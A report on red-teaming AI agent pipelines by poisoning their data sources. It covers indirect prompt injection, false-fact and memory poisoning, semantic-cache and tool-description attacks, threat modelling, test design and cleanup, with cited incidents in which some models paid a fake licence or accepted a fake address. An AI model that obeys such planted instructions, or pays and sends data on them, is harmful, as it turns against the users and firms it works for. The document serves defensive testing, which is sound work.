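# Red-teaming AI agent pipelines by poisoning their data sources

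## What it means to attack an agent pipeline through its data

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by reading data, calling tools and acting on the results. An agent pipeline is a chain of agents in which each agent's output is the next one's input. Pipelines read a lot of material that their owners did not write, such as web pages, e-mails, shared documents and public code. Someone who can change that material can often change what the pipeline does, without any access to the pipeline itself. A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A pipeline's owner can ask a red team to plant corrupted data and record what happens, to learn how much an attacker could change the pipeline's behavior.

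### A small pipeline and what it reads

Suppose a manufacturer uses three agents to buy valves. A research agent looks for suppliers and writes a comparison. A purchasing agent checks the comparison against company rules and drafts an order. A payment agent sends the order and pays the invoice.

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so these agents depend on ordinary software around them. A tool is a function, such as a web search or a bank transfer, that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. The software carries out the call and pastes the result into the model's input. The model chooses among its tools by reading a short description of each. In retrieval, the software searches a stored collection, such as the firm's old contracts, and copies the best-matching passages into the input. Memory is text that an agent saves in one session and reads in a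 later one, perhaps a note that a certain supplier delivers late.

An upstream source is any place the pipeline takes data from. Here that includes suppliers' websites, incoming e-mail, the contract store, the tools' results and descriptions, and the saved notes. Poisoning means placing content in an upstream source so that the pipeline takes actions or reaches conclusions its owner does not want. A malicious supplier could poison several of these sources, because it can write anything on its own website, can send e-mail, and probably drafted some of the contracts.

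### Why planted text works

Before each step, the software assembles one long input from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and whatever the agent has fetched so far. The model processes this input as what Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, calls "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" (words or fragments of words), and generates a continuation. If a supplier's page contains a sentence that reads like an order from the developer, the model has only its wording and position to indicate that it isn't one, and models sometimes get this wrong.

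Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by sending commands and values separately, so that a customer's name can never run as a command. Language models have no such separation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) explains that applications combine developer instructions and third-party data in a single natural-language context, with no reliable way to preserve the boundary. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, lists several partial substitutes, including marking fetched text as untrusted and training models to rank some instructions above others. These methods make a model less likely to obey planted text, but they do not rule it out, because the model has learned a tendency that nothing in the software enforces. Google's security staff seem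 to expect no final fix, as Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### Orders, false facts and poison that waits

The most familiar way to poison an agent's data is to hide instructions in text that the agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking. For example, the valve supplier hides a line in its web page instructing any AI reader to rank the supplier first, or to forward rival quotes to an outside address. The attack is "indirect" because the manufacturer's own agent fetches the text, so the attacker never types anything into the system.

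The supplier could instead publish a false safety certificate, or send an invoice with a changed account number. This is false-fact poisoning, in which the documents contain no instructions, only false information that the agents then act on. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still pay the forged invoice, and a filter that searches for suspicious commands would find none. Defenders have to check the claim against a source that the attacker does not control.

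Orders and false facts can both take effect at once, or they can stay in the system and act later. An e-mail might lead the research agent to save a note that the supplier has passed an audit. Someone deletes the e-mail, the note remains, and next month it tips an order. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, already described how an attacker could make an injection outlast a session by getting a copy of it into memory. The delay turns out to be common. In a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, treat the gap between insertion and activation as a recurring property, and they divide an attack into six stages:

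1. The attacker inserts the content somewhere.
2. The agent comes across it, for example through a search or a retrieval step.
3. The agent interprets it as an instruction, as evidence or as a voice of authority.
4. The agent acts on it.
5. The effect persists, or spreads to other components and other agents.
6. Defenders detect the attack, contain it and clean up.

The first and fourth stages may occur weeks apart and in different parts of the system. A red team that plants poison and inspects only the next answer will therefore miss some of the poison's effects.

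### Poisoning at run time and poisoning in training

"Data poisoning" can refer to attacks at training time or at run time. In training-time poisoning, the older meaning, the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. The damage is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so everyone who uses the model receives it. This report covers run-time poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts what the pipeline reads while it works and leaves the model itself unchanged. Removing the corrupted content usually ends the effect, unless an agent has already copied it into memory or into its own output.

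Poisoning training data and poisoning the data an agent reads at run time require different kinds of access. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur, and puts training data and pretraining in separate categories from retrieval, memory and tool use. It also distinguishes an attacker who can inject data from one who can write to a retrieval collection. Greshake and colleagues compare their run-time attack to planting a backdoor in a model, but point out that it takes less technical skill and money and almost no control over the model. Run-time attacks are also easier for testers, since a company that rents its model from a laboratory cannot inspect the training data but can quickly plant a document in its own contract store.

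### Why a test of the model alone is not enough

Testing a model by itself typically means typing hostile requests into it and reading the replies, which covers the case where the user is the attacker. In the valve pipeline, the user is an employee who wants valves, and the owner controls the standing instructions. The hostile text comes from strangers, through sources that the model's maker has never seen. Truong-Le and colleagues write that once a model has tools, memory and retrieval, the security boundary encloses the whole workflow of data, permissions and outside services.

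An experiment by Khodayari and colleagues shows how much the surrounding software can matter. In 5,200 trials they had 13 models summarise web pages that contained injections, and they varied the form in which the page reached the model. The measure of interest is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, an attempt here being one model's summary of one page. It peaked at 8%, among smaller models, when the software had stripped the page down to plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate lay between 0.2% and 1.1%. A developer who picks a text extractor for convenience may thus be making a security decision. (The task was only to summarise, so these rates say little about agents that can send mail or spend money.)

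The risk also depends on the agent's permissions, which can differ between two agents built on the same model. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report for the security firm Forcepoint, Sewani rates a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk, and an agent that can send e-mail, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target.

An owner also can't simply look up which safeguards work. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source explicitly linked a safeguard to an attack, but the safeguard had been directly assessed against that attack in only 278 of them, about 42%.

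### A short history

Research on data poisoning predates language-model agents by many years, and the early work focused on training data. In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov showed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that a single well-chosen training example could noticeably raise a classifier's error rate.

Prompt injection first drew attention in 2022 as something users typed into chatbots. In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that the injected prompt could also come from someone other than the user. Text on a web page, invisible to human visitors, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. The researchers compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, and anticipated injections that would spread from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm. Benchmarks for agents followed in 2024, including InjecAgent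 and AgentDojo. AgentDojo ran agents in simulated email, banking and travel applications and planted instructions in the data their tools returned.

Commercial products were still open to well-known forms of prompt injection almost three years after discussion of the problem began. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report every day on an AI tool with this vulnerability. By the middle of the month his reports had covered ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, among other products (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*).

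### Attacks outside the laboratory

Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from researchers who attacked systems to show that the attacks were possible. In 2026, several groups searched for injections that other people had planted.

The most careful count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who are not selling a product. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, checking 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After excluding tutorials and news articles that only quote such phrases, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one address in 124,000. Adding results from two search services that scan internet-facing servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Only 54 templates account for 95% of the injections.

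Many of the injections have no criminal purpose. Around 4,000 are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to unmask AI bots, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. In the Common Crawl portion, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections themselves. The rest are more worrying for a pipeline's owner, because outsiders had posted them in job advertisements, marketplace listings, comments and similar content on sites the owner might have good reason to trust. The count is a minimum, since a search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording and cannot find false-fact poisoning.

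There is less evidence about the trend. Google scanned several Common Crawl snapshots using phrase matching, classification by its Gemini model and human review. It found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it published no absolute number, so the increase could be a few pages or many. Most of what it found was pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at data theft were crude.

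Security firms, which sell defences against these attacks, report a more serious threat. Unit 42 presents 12 cases from live websites and 22 techniques for building and hiding the planted text. The most common aim in its data was irrelevant output (28.6%), ahead of data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). One page advertising a scam product contained 24 injections aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed reviewer. Sewani lists ten cases, including a page with step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. That site is also on Unit 42's list, so the two counts overlap. Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but presents only the pages and no record of an agent obeying one.

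Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) goes further by testing live malicious pages on the firm's own agents. Zscaler, too, sells defences. One site posed as documentation for a software library and claimed that fixing an error required a $3 licence. Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and no real money, and tried 26 models. Counting models rather than attempts, four of the 26 paid: two Llama 3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all released before 2026.

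The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text presented the fake address as the authoritative one. When the agent could also see the genuine site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted it in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. The page mixed orders with false claims, so the test cannot show which of them misled the models.

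Poisoned data with a delayed effect has been found in real e-mail traffic too. Microsoft (2026), also a vendor of security products, reviewed AI-related links in e-mails over 60 days and found about 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. The companies had put the prompts behind buttons that offer to summarise a page. Clicking a button opens the reader's AI assistant with a prefilled request to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft does not report how many assistants stored the note, and the effect varied between assistants and over time.

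Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that another security vendor, Proofpoint, has found criminals developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection on closed forums. Cybersecurity Dive gives the price as $150 a month. The prompts go into PDFs, e-mails and calendar invitations as well as web pages, so a crawl of the public web will miss those sent to an inbox.

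## Mapping the data sources and setting the rules of the test

A pipeline usually reads more sources than a red team has time to poison. The team therefore starts by listing the sources, deciding what kind of attacker to imitate, and agreeing with the pipeline's owner on what it may do. Errors at this stage tend to stay hidden, because the team won't test a source that is missing from the list.

### Listing the sources

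The inventory has one row for each source and answers six questions about it:

- Who can write to the source, and what would it cost them? Anyone can send an e-mail for nothing, while altering an entry in an official company register takes forged papers or a break-in.
- How often do the agents read it?
- Which agents depend on it, either directly or through another agent's output?
- What may those agents do without a person's approval?
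- What checks already exist, such as verification of an e-mail's sender?
- On which facts should the pipeline believe it?

The last question borrows from Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, who built a benchmark at Amazon of 90 office, software and marketplace tasks. In one task, a buyer's evidence in a dispute cites a refund of $1,074.99, while the platform's own order record authorises $899.99. The buyer is a good source on why he or she wants the money back, but the order record decides how much. Once the inventory records such rules, testers can tell when poisoning has worked even if the planted text contains no order, because the pipeline took a figure from a source with no authority over it. (The paper calls any such attempt an injection, whatever its wording.)

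The question about permissions needs the most care. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) singles out agents that have access to private data, read untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". Such an agent can read a secret and send it out in an ordinary message. In a pipeline, the three abilities may be split among agents, with one reading strangers' web pages, another reading the firm's contracts and a third sending the mail. The inventory should therefore list the permissions of every agent downstream of a source, not just those of the first agent to read it.

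Logs are a better basis for mapping data sources than architecture diagrams or dashboards. A few weeks of logs from ordinary work, covering every fetch, tool call and memory read, will usually reveal sources that nobody remembered. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that each agent's display shows only that agent's tools, so no single view contains the whole chain. The same paper catalogues 193 threats to multi-agent systems. An AI model generated the original list of about 1,700 candidates and one certified professional did the first expert review, so the catalogue is more useful for prompting discussion than as evidence of what attackers do.

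*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a shorter checklist of seven boundaries where trust can fail. Six lie between user and agent, outside content and agent, planning and execution, agent and tool, the running program and its host machine, and memory and future sessions. The seventh is the supply chain. Poisoned data mostly enters through content, tools, memory and the supply chain. The other boundaries matter more for how much damage it does.

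### Sources that teams forget

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software. An outside company often writes them and can change them after the owner's review. The inventory should list a tool's description and its results as separate sources, since different people may control them.

Everyone knows about shared memory but misjudges who can write to it. Officially, only the firm's own agents can. But when an agent summarises a supplier's e-mail into a note, the supplier gains a way to write there too, so the list of writers has to include everyone whose text might end up in a note.

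Retries can add a data source without anyone choosing it. When a tool call fails, the software typically tries again, and the second answer may come from a different server. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, examined 147 recorded runs of agents on two benchmarks. In 45 of them, agents repeated a tool call after an error without verifying that the retry reached the same endpoint. The runs contained no attacks, so the count measures how common unverified retries are but not how often someone could exploit them. If the software switches to a free currency service when the usual one fails, the free service needs its own row.

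Cached results are probably the least obvious case. A cache stores answers so that the software can reuse them without running the model again, and a "semantic" cache reuses an answer when a new question resembles an old one. As *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes, the software turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the stored vectors. If the cosine of the angle between two vectors reaches a set threshold, the user gets the stored answer. An attacker can therefore write a question that leads the model to give a harmful answer and has a vector close to that of a common question. The cache then returns the harmful answer to later users who ask the common question.

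Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, tested a version of this attack in which the two questions have quite different meanings. They sent only ordinary queries and could not see inside the cache. The victim's question retrieved the planted entry (a hit) in 86% of cases. The hit rate was 90.6% in a test with agents, where a hit could make the agent reuse the wrong tool call. The attack works only if the attacker and the victim share a cache, so an owner should ask whether its provider keeps one cache for many customers.

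### Checking the list against known attacks

Testers can find gaps in the inventory by checking it against the six stages, from insertion to clean-up, in the review by Truong-Le and colleagues. The question about writers covers insertion, the question about reading covers the agent's encounter with the poison, and permissions and existing checks cover action and detection. The test itself will measure how the agent interprets the content. To cover persistence, the inventory also needs to list where the agents store copies of what they read.

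The review sorts 284 distinct attacks into eight classes. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting tools to models. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent installs for a particular kind of job.

| Attack class | Attacks | What defines the class |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 | Someone manipulates a tool's description, parameters or behavior |
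| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | The model treats planted text as instructions |
| Agent skills and supply chain | 51 | A reusable skill, package or dependency carries the attack |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | The attack cannot work without corrupted memory or a corrupted document collection |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | The attack exploits the agent's ability to run code or operate a computer |
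| Backdoors | 19 | Hidden behavior waits for a trigger |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | The attack depends on messages between agents |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | The attacker distorts the agent's goal or its division of the task into steps |

The classes describe how an attack works but give little information about where it enters the pipeline. The review treats an instruction hidden in a web page and the same instruction hidden in an e-mail as one attack, because both exploit the model's confusion of data with instructions. A red team has to test them separately because different people can write to each source and different filters guard it. A test of run-time data also excludes backdoors in the model's parameters, but testers can plant harmless equivalents of those found in skills, workflows or tools.

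The review records separately where each attack enters and what triggers it, which is its most useful feature for planning a test. The most common pairing, with 33 attacks, is a poisoned tool description that takes effect when the agent selects or calls the tool. In 28 attacks, outside content takes effect as soon as the agent processes it. Skill packages account for 22 attacks that begin when code is run or built, and 11 that begin at installation, loading or update. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval, 31 take effect only when the agent retrieves or recalls the poisoned item.

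Each test case needs a place for the poison and an event that should activate it, and the testers have to make sure the event happens. If they plant a false note about a supplier in memory, they must also run a later order that would lead an agent to look up the supplier. Otherwise they will record a failed attack even though no agent had reason to retrieve the note.

As Truong-Le and colleagues warn, the numbers in the table measure how much researchers have written about each class, not how often attackers use it. The counts also depend somewhat on who did the coding. Working independently, the two coders identified 367 different attacks between them, but only 164 in common. They agreed on the class for 79% of the 159 shared attacks that both had classified. An owner should therefore not skip goal manipulation just because it has 11 entries, or spend a quarter of the budget on tools just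 because they have 70.

### What the attacker can reach and know

A claim that a pipeline "resisted poisoning" means little unless the reader knows who the attacker was assumed to be. For a purchasing pipeline, the attacker that Zhang, Bertran and colleagues describe is a sensible starting point. This attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a vendor or a buyer, who can write only to their own source and must plant everything before the run begins. They know the public structure of the environment and can foresee which decisions will draw on their material, but they do not know the user's exact task and cannot see internal records or the agent's reasoning.

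Other researchers give the attacker more knowledge and more chances to test attacks. In *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), the attacker may know or guess the task and the main steps of the workflow, and may rehearse on a comparable system. Rehearsal seems realistic, since anyone can rent the models that most pipelines use. *AutoPI* (2026) goes further with a "deliberately permissive" assumption. Its automated attacker knows the user's current task, tries many times, and sees after each attempt whether the attack succeeded and what the agent did. The paper justifies this by arguing that once a model resists most stock attacks, the remaining question is whether any technique can break it.

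*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that some earlier work overstates what real attackers can do by letting the attacker change anything in the agent's surroundings. In a purchasing test, an attacker who can rewrite rival suppliers' quotes and the firm's own contracts will nearly always win, so the owner would learn very little about the danger from an ordinary dishonest supplier or about which source to protect first.

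An assumption that is too narrow makes a weak pipeline look strong. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, attacked agents in the AgentDojo test environment on 80 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. Against GPT-5, a model from 2025, attack text that they had tuned on small open models succeeded in under 1% of attempts. When the attacking program could query GPT-5 itself, the rate rose to just under 5%. Over four separate runs, the better of two variants broke 30% of the pairs at least once. A tester who had assumed no query access would have reported almost complete safety. (The two tests also used different search methods, so access probably does not explain the whole gap.)

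Knowing the exact task made less difference in these experiments. Attacks written for one particular task succeeded in 4.5% of attempts on GPT-5, and attacks written to work across a range of tasks succeeded in 4.7%. But the general attacks failed every time on travel bookings, which their practice tasks had not included. So an attacker may not need to know which order the firm is about to place, but it probably helps to know that the agents handle orders, which suppliers do know.

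An attack can be less likely to succeed when the attacker guesses details about the target wrongly. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested planted text that addressed the model and its user by name. With GPT-4o, correct names raised the success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, while a wrong name for either one cut it to about 23%. These scores are old, but they suggest that testers should have some of their simulated attackers guess wrong.

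Tests that make generous assumptions about the attacker's abilities support different conclusions from tests that make narrow ones, so it is worth running both and reporting them separately. A pipeline that withstands a strong attacker will probably withstand a weaker one too. If it fails, the owner knows that a weakness exists but not whether an ordinary supplier could find it. It is more alarming if a very limited attacker succeeds, but if that attacker fails, the result is only weak evidence of safety.

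The assumption about the attacker has several parts, which need not be equally generous. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by letting it change only one tool response, or a few unprivileged files, in each task. But the attacker sometimes saw the complete record of what its target did, and often the probabilities the target had assigned to words, which is more than an outsider could normally get. Testers should state separately what the attacker can write to, what it knows in advance, how many times it may try, what it sees after each try and what it may not touch. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), the attacker can influence retrieved content and tool outputs, but cannot edit the system prompt, the defence or the code that scores the result. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) also keeps reference attacks and answer keys away from its automated attacker.

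Zhang, Bertran and colleagues also assume that the agent's task will reach the poisoned decision. They pair each attack with such a task and state that they measure the attack's effect given that match. This is a reasonable way to run experiments, but it leaves out how often tasks reach the poisoned decision in practice. If an attack works in 10% of the runs that read a certain page, and one order in five involves reading that page, the attack affects about 2% of orders. The one-in-five figure would come from the inventory, which records how often pages are read.

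### A purchasing pipeline with five sources

Suppose the valve buyer now runs five agents. A collector gathers web pages, e-mails and files. An extractor turns them into a standard record with prices, delivery dates, certificates and account numbers. An analyst compares the suppliers, a buyer places the order, and a payments agent pays the invoice. The pipeline has five upstream sources: web pages, supplier e-mails, a document store of contracts and policies, third-party tools for exchange rates and shipping quotes, and a shared memory of notes about suppliers.

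The table scores each source from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on four criteria. A 3 for existing checks means there are none. The facts and scores are invented for illustration.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who reads it, and how often | What it can lead to | Existing checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier e-mails | 3: anyone, free of charge | 3: collector, for every order | 3: payment to a wrong account | 2: spam filter and sender verification | 11 |
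| Shared memory | 2: only agents, but partly from outsiders' text | 3: all five agents, for every order | 3: the same error on many orders | 3: none | 11 |
| Web pages | 3: any supplier, on its own site | 2: collector, when seeking new suppliers | 2: a poor choice of supplier | 2: list of blocked sites | 9 |
| Third-party tools | 1: the provider, or someone who breaks in | 3: analyst and buyer, for every order | 2: a wrong price or delivery date | 2: one review at installation | 8 |
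| Document store | 2: staff, and suppliers who draft contracts | 2: analyst, for about half of orders | 2: wrong payment terms | 1: an employee approves each upload | 7 |

Adding up these scores is crude because it treats a step from 1 to 2 as equally important in every column, and it can understate the risk from a source that is hard to corrupt but would be disastrous if corrupted. As a simple precaution, the team can check whether small changes alter the order. Here, no one-point change to a single score lifts another source above e-mail and memory, so the team can be fairly comfortable starting with those two. The ranking of the other three is less stable. For example, if the shipping tool could also trigger payments, third-party tools would tie with web pages.

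The red team should test e-mail first, because an outsider can reach it directly and most attacks on the memory would probably have to pass through it. The team plays a supplier who has a mailbox and a website and knows that the firm buys valves, but doesn't know what it will order next. One set of test e-mails contains hidden instructions to change the account number on file. Another set contains no instructions, only an invoice with a false account number. Both sets aim to cause the same wrong payment, so a difference in their success rates would show whether the pipeline is more vulnerable to instructions or to false information.

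The testers next try to poison memory in two ways. In the first, they send e-mails that might lead an agent to save a false note, then run new orders to see if the note has any effect. If no agent saves the note, the team still won't know what a poisoned note could do. In the second, the owner lets the testers write one directly into memory. Similarly, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which covers security tests at financial institutions, lets testers who cannot reach the next stage of an attack receive a "leg-up", meaning information or access that they failed to obtain by themselves. The report on the test must say where the testers had this help, or readers will mistake a test of the later stages for a complete attack.

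Each of these early attacks should use a single source. *Blocking at the Boundary* applies this rule so that every effect can be attributed to one source, although the planted content may appear in several places within that source. An e-mail that ends up in memory still counts as an e-mail attack. If the testers had poisoned both the mailbox and the memory, they could not tell from a wrong payment which of the two needed the stronger defence. Real attackers can combine sources, so the plan should also include combined attacks, after the single-source ones.

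### A copy or the live system

Most poisoning tests should run on a copy of the pipeline. In a live test, agents may copy the poison into records that nobody thought to include. The Commission also warns that tests on live systems can crash them and can destroy, alter or disclose data. The EU regulation still requires live testing, because its purpose is to find out how well a whole institution, including its staff, withstands an attack, but the Commission restricts these tests to institutions for which the risk is justified.

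A copy is only informative if it resembles the live system, with the same models, standing instructions, tools, permissions and checks, and a realistic stock of old notes and documents. A test on an empty memory would miss any attack that depends on what the agents' memory already contains. If the copy contains real contracts or personal data, the owner has to protect it as carefully as the live system.

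AgentDojo shows how to build a simulated environment from scratch. Debenedetti and colleagues created four settings: an office workspace with e-mail, calendar and file storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and online banking. Each setting contains made-up data and software tools that read or change it. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill described in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task within each setting.

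| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The data contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an e-mail, and the test program fills them with attack text. Each user task has a list of the tool calls that solve it, which helps testers put the attack text where the agent will read it. After the run, ordinary code inspects the mailbox or bank account to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the attack text might hijack it too.

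The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later fixed faults in the benchmark and added more serious kinds of harm. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes three additions. In the first, the attacker tries to make the agent download and run an untrusted program, using a command line inside a container, an isolated environment that stands in for the user's computer. In the second, the attacker tries to make the agent steal large amounts of user data, such as all the files in the user's cloud storage. In the third, the attacker tries to make it send a personalised phishing e-mail to everyone the user has a meeting with. CAISI also recommends reporting results for each injection task, since an average combines harmless outcomes, such as a stray e-mail, with serious ones, such as the loss of all the user's files.

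A test of the valve buyer could follow the same plan, with a simulated inbox, contract store, set of notes and payment ledger. The code would check each payment in the ledger against the account number on the signed contract. The test would also have to cover a user who gives an agent several tasks over time without clearing its context. The original AgentDojo did not, so it could not show poison that takes effect only in a later task. AgentDojo also tests one agent at a time, but this test needs at least two, because the extractor's output has to reach the analyst. Newer environments are closer to real work in other ways. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn has longer workflows and includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't pass by ignoring every instruction it finds.

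### Harmless stand-ins, marked records and the clean baseline

The testers need to see whether an agent would have done harm without letting it do any, so they use stand-ins for real tools and data. Zscaler used a payment tool with no real money behind it, CAISI used a container, and *GPT-Red* uses simulated private data as the target for theft. In the purchasing pipeline, the payment tool can write to a test ledger, and outgoing mail can go to mailboxes the red team owns. Each stand-in should look the same to the agent as the real tool, including its description and error messages, because a tool called "fake_payment" might well change what the agent does.

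A marked test record is a harmless planted item with a unique mark that shows where poisoned data travels and whether anyone notices it. *AgentSecBench* uses two kinds of mark. The first is a protected string, or canary, that the agent should never reveal, so its appearance in the output proves a leak. The second is a harmless token, and the attack counts as successful if the agent produces it.

The mark that identifies a planted item has to survive rewriting as the data moves through the pipeline. The extractor might drop an odd reference number from an invoice but keep the price, so it is often better to make the false fact itself distinctive, such as a price of $1,043.17 that appears nowhere else in the firm's records. Each planted item should have its own value. Some systems can also label data automatically. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a technique that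 tags data with its origin and keeps the tag through every stage, which helps investigators find the source of a compromise.

The team first runs the same tasks without poison to get a clean baseline, because agents make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. If the analyst picks the wrong supplier in 8 of 100 clean runs and in 11 of 100 poisoned runs, most of the errors in the poisoned runs are probably unrelated to the attack. Clean runs also expose tasks that the agents cannot do at all. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues checked that every task was solvable and ran all 90 without an attack for each combination of model and defence. Without this step, an agent can seem secure when it is only incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that less capable models were often harder to attack, and suggested that these models failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection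 had worked.

### Permission, secrecy and stopping

The owner of a pipeline can authorise attacks only on its own systems. Supplier websites, public code repositories and online marketplaces belong to other people, and poisoned data on a public page could also reach other companies' agents. The red team can usually avoid these problems by building a replica of the supplier's site that only the test pipeline can reach, sending mail from its own accounts and keeping private copies of code packages. If the test has to involve an outside provider's tool or model, the team should get written consent first.

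Some pipelines cross company boundaries, so no participant can examine the whole pipeline. For this case, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes joint red-teaming, where several organisations evaluate the combined system in a shared environment. The valve buyer, for example, could run a joint test with a large supplier whose agents negotiate with the buyer.

How many people should know about the test depends on what it measures. The Commission wants its tests to be secret because security staff who expect an attack will be more alert than usual, which changes the outcome. Its rules limit knowledge of the test to a control team, which should be as small as possible and have a leader with enough authority to direct the test. Anyone else is told only for strong reasons and with the test managers' agreement. A poisoning test needs the same secrecy if it is meant to measure detection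 delay, the time from when the poison arrives to when it is discovered. If the test runs on an isolated copy and measures only the agents' behavior, there is little reason to hide it from staff.

The Commission also requires the active phase of a secret test to last at least 12 weeks. Poison stored in memory and triggered only by a particular kind of order could need at least that long to take effect on a live system, though on a copy the testers can run the later orders without waiting.

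The control team should agree on stop conditions before the testers plant anything. For the purchasing pipeline, the test should stop if:

- a marked record turns up outside the test environment;
- an agent contacts a real supplier or tries to move real money;
- the testers can no longer account for every item they planted;
- a real attack or a serious fault occurs, and staff cannot separate its traces from those of the test.

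The exercise can continue after the staff discover it. In exceptional cases the Commission allows "catch-and-release", in which the testers resume after the defenders detect them. The team would note the time of detection and label everything after it as a test with informed defenders.

### Removing the poison

If the test ran on a copy, the team can remove the planted items by deleting the whole environment, provided nothing has left it. On a live system, the team also has to find whatever the agents made from those items. It should keep a ledger from the first day of each planted item's location, time and mark. It should then search for the marks in memory, the document store and its search index, caches, the agents' saved outputs and any backups that staff might restore. This search would miss unmarked content, such as a remark that a supplier is cheap, which an agent based on a false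 price. Restoring memory from a snapshot taken before the test is therefore safer. The team can then add back genuine notes from the test period after someone has read them.

The team should run the clean tasks once more at the end. If the pipeline now favours the invented supplier, or makes errors it did not make before, some of the poison may remain, and the team should keep looking for it before closing the test.

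## Poisoning documents, web pages and tool descriptions

Content that an agent reads during a task can change the outcome only if the software copies it into the model's input and it then alters what the model writes next, whether that is an answer or a tool call. Getting into the input is hard for a planted document, which may compete with millions of others. It is easier for an e-mail that the collector agent reads routinely, and a tool's description is usually in the input before the task begins.

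### Document stores

Suppose the valve buyer's analyst asks the contract store for a supplier's payment terms. The software compares the question's vector with that of each passage and copies the closest few, often five, into the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages. To affect the answer, a false clause has to be among the passages copied, and the model has to use it instead of any genuine clauses copied with it.

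*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and presents an attack designed to meet both. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved passages.) The simulated attacker could add texts to the store but could not read it or query the model. Each planted text had one part that closely matched the expected question, so that the search would retrieve it, and a short passage that stated a false answer as fact. The team planted five such texts per question in three collections and tested 100 questions on each. With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions for the collection of about 2.7 million texts, 99% for the one of about 5.2 million and 91% for the one of about 8.8 million.

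Comparison attacks on the smallest collection show what happens when a text meets only one condition. The middle column gives the share of the five retrieved passages that were planted.

| Planted text | Planted share of retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, with no false answer | 100% | 3% |
| Text optimised only to force the answer from the model | 0% | 2% |
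| An explicit order to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The false passage without the part that aids retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| The full attack | 96% | 97% |

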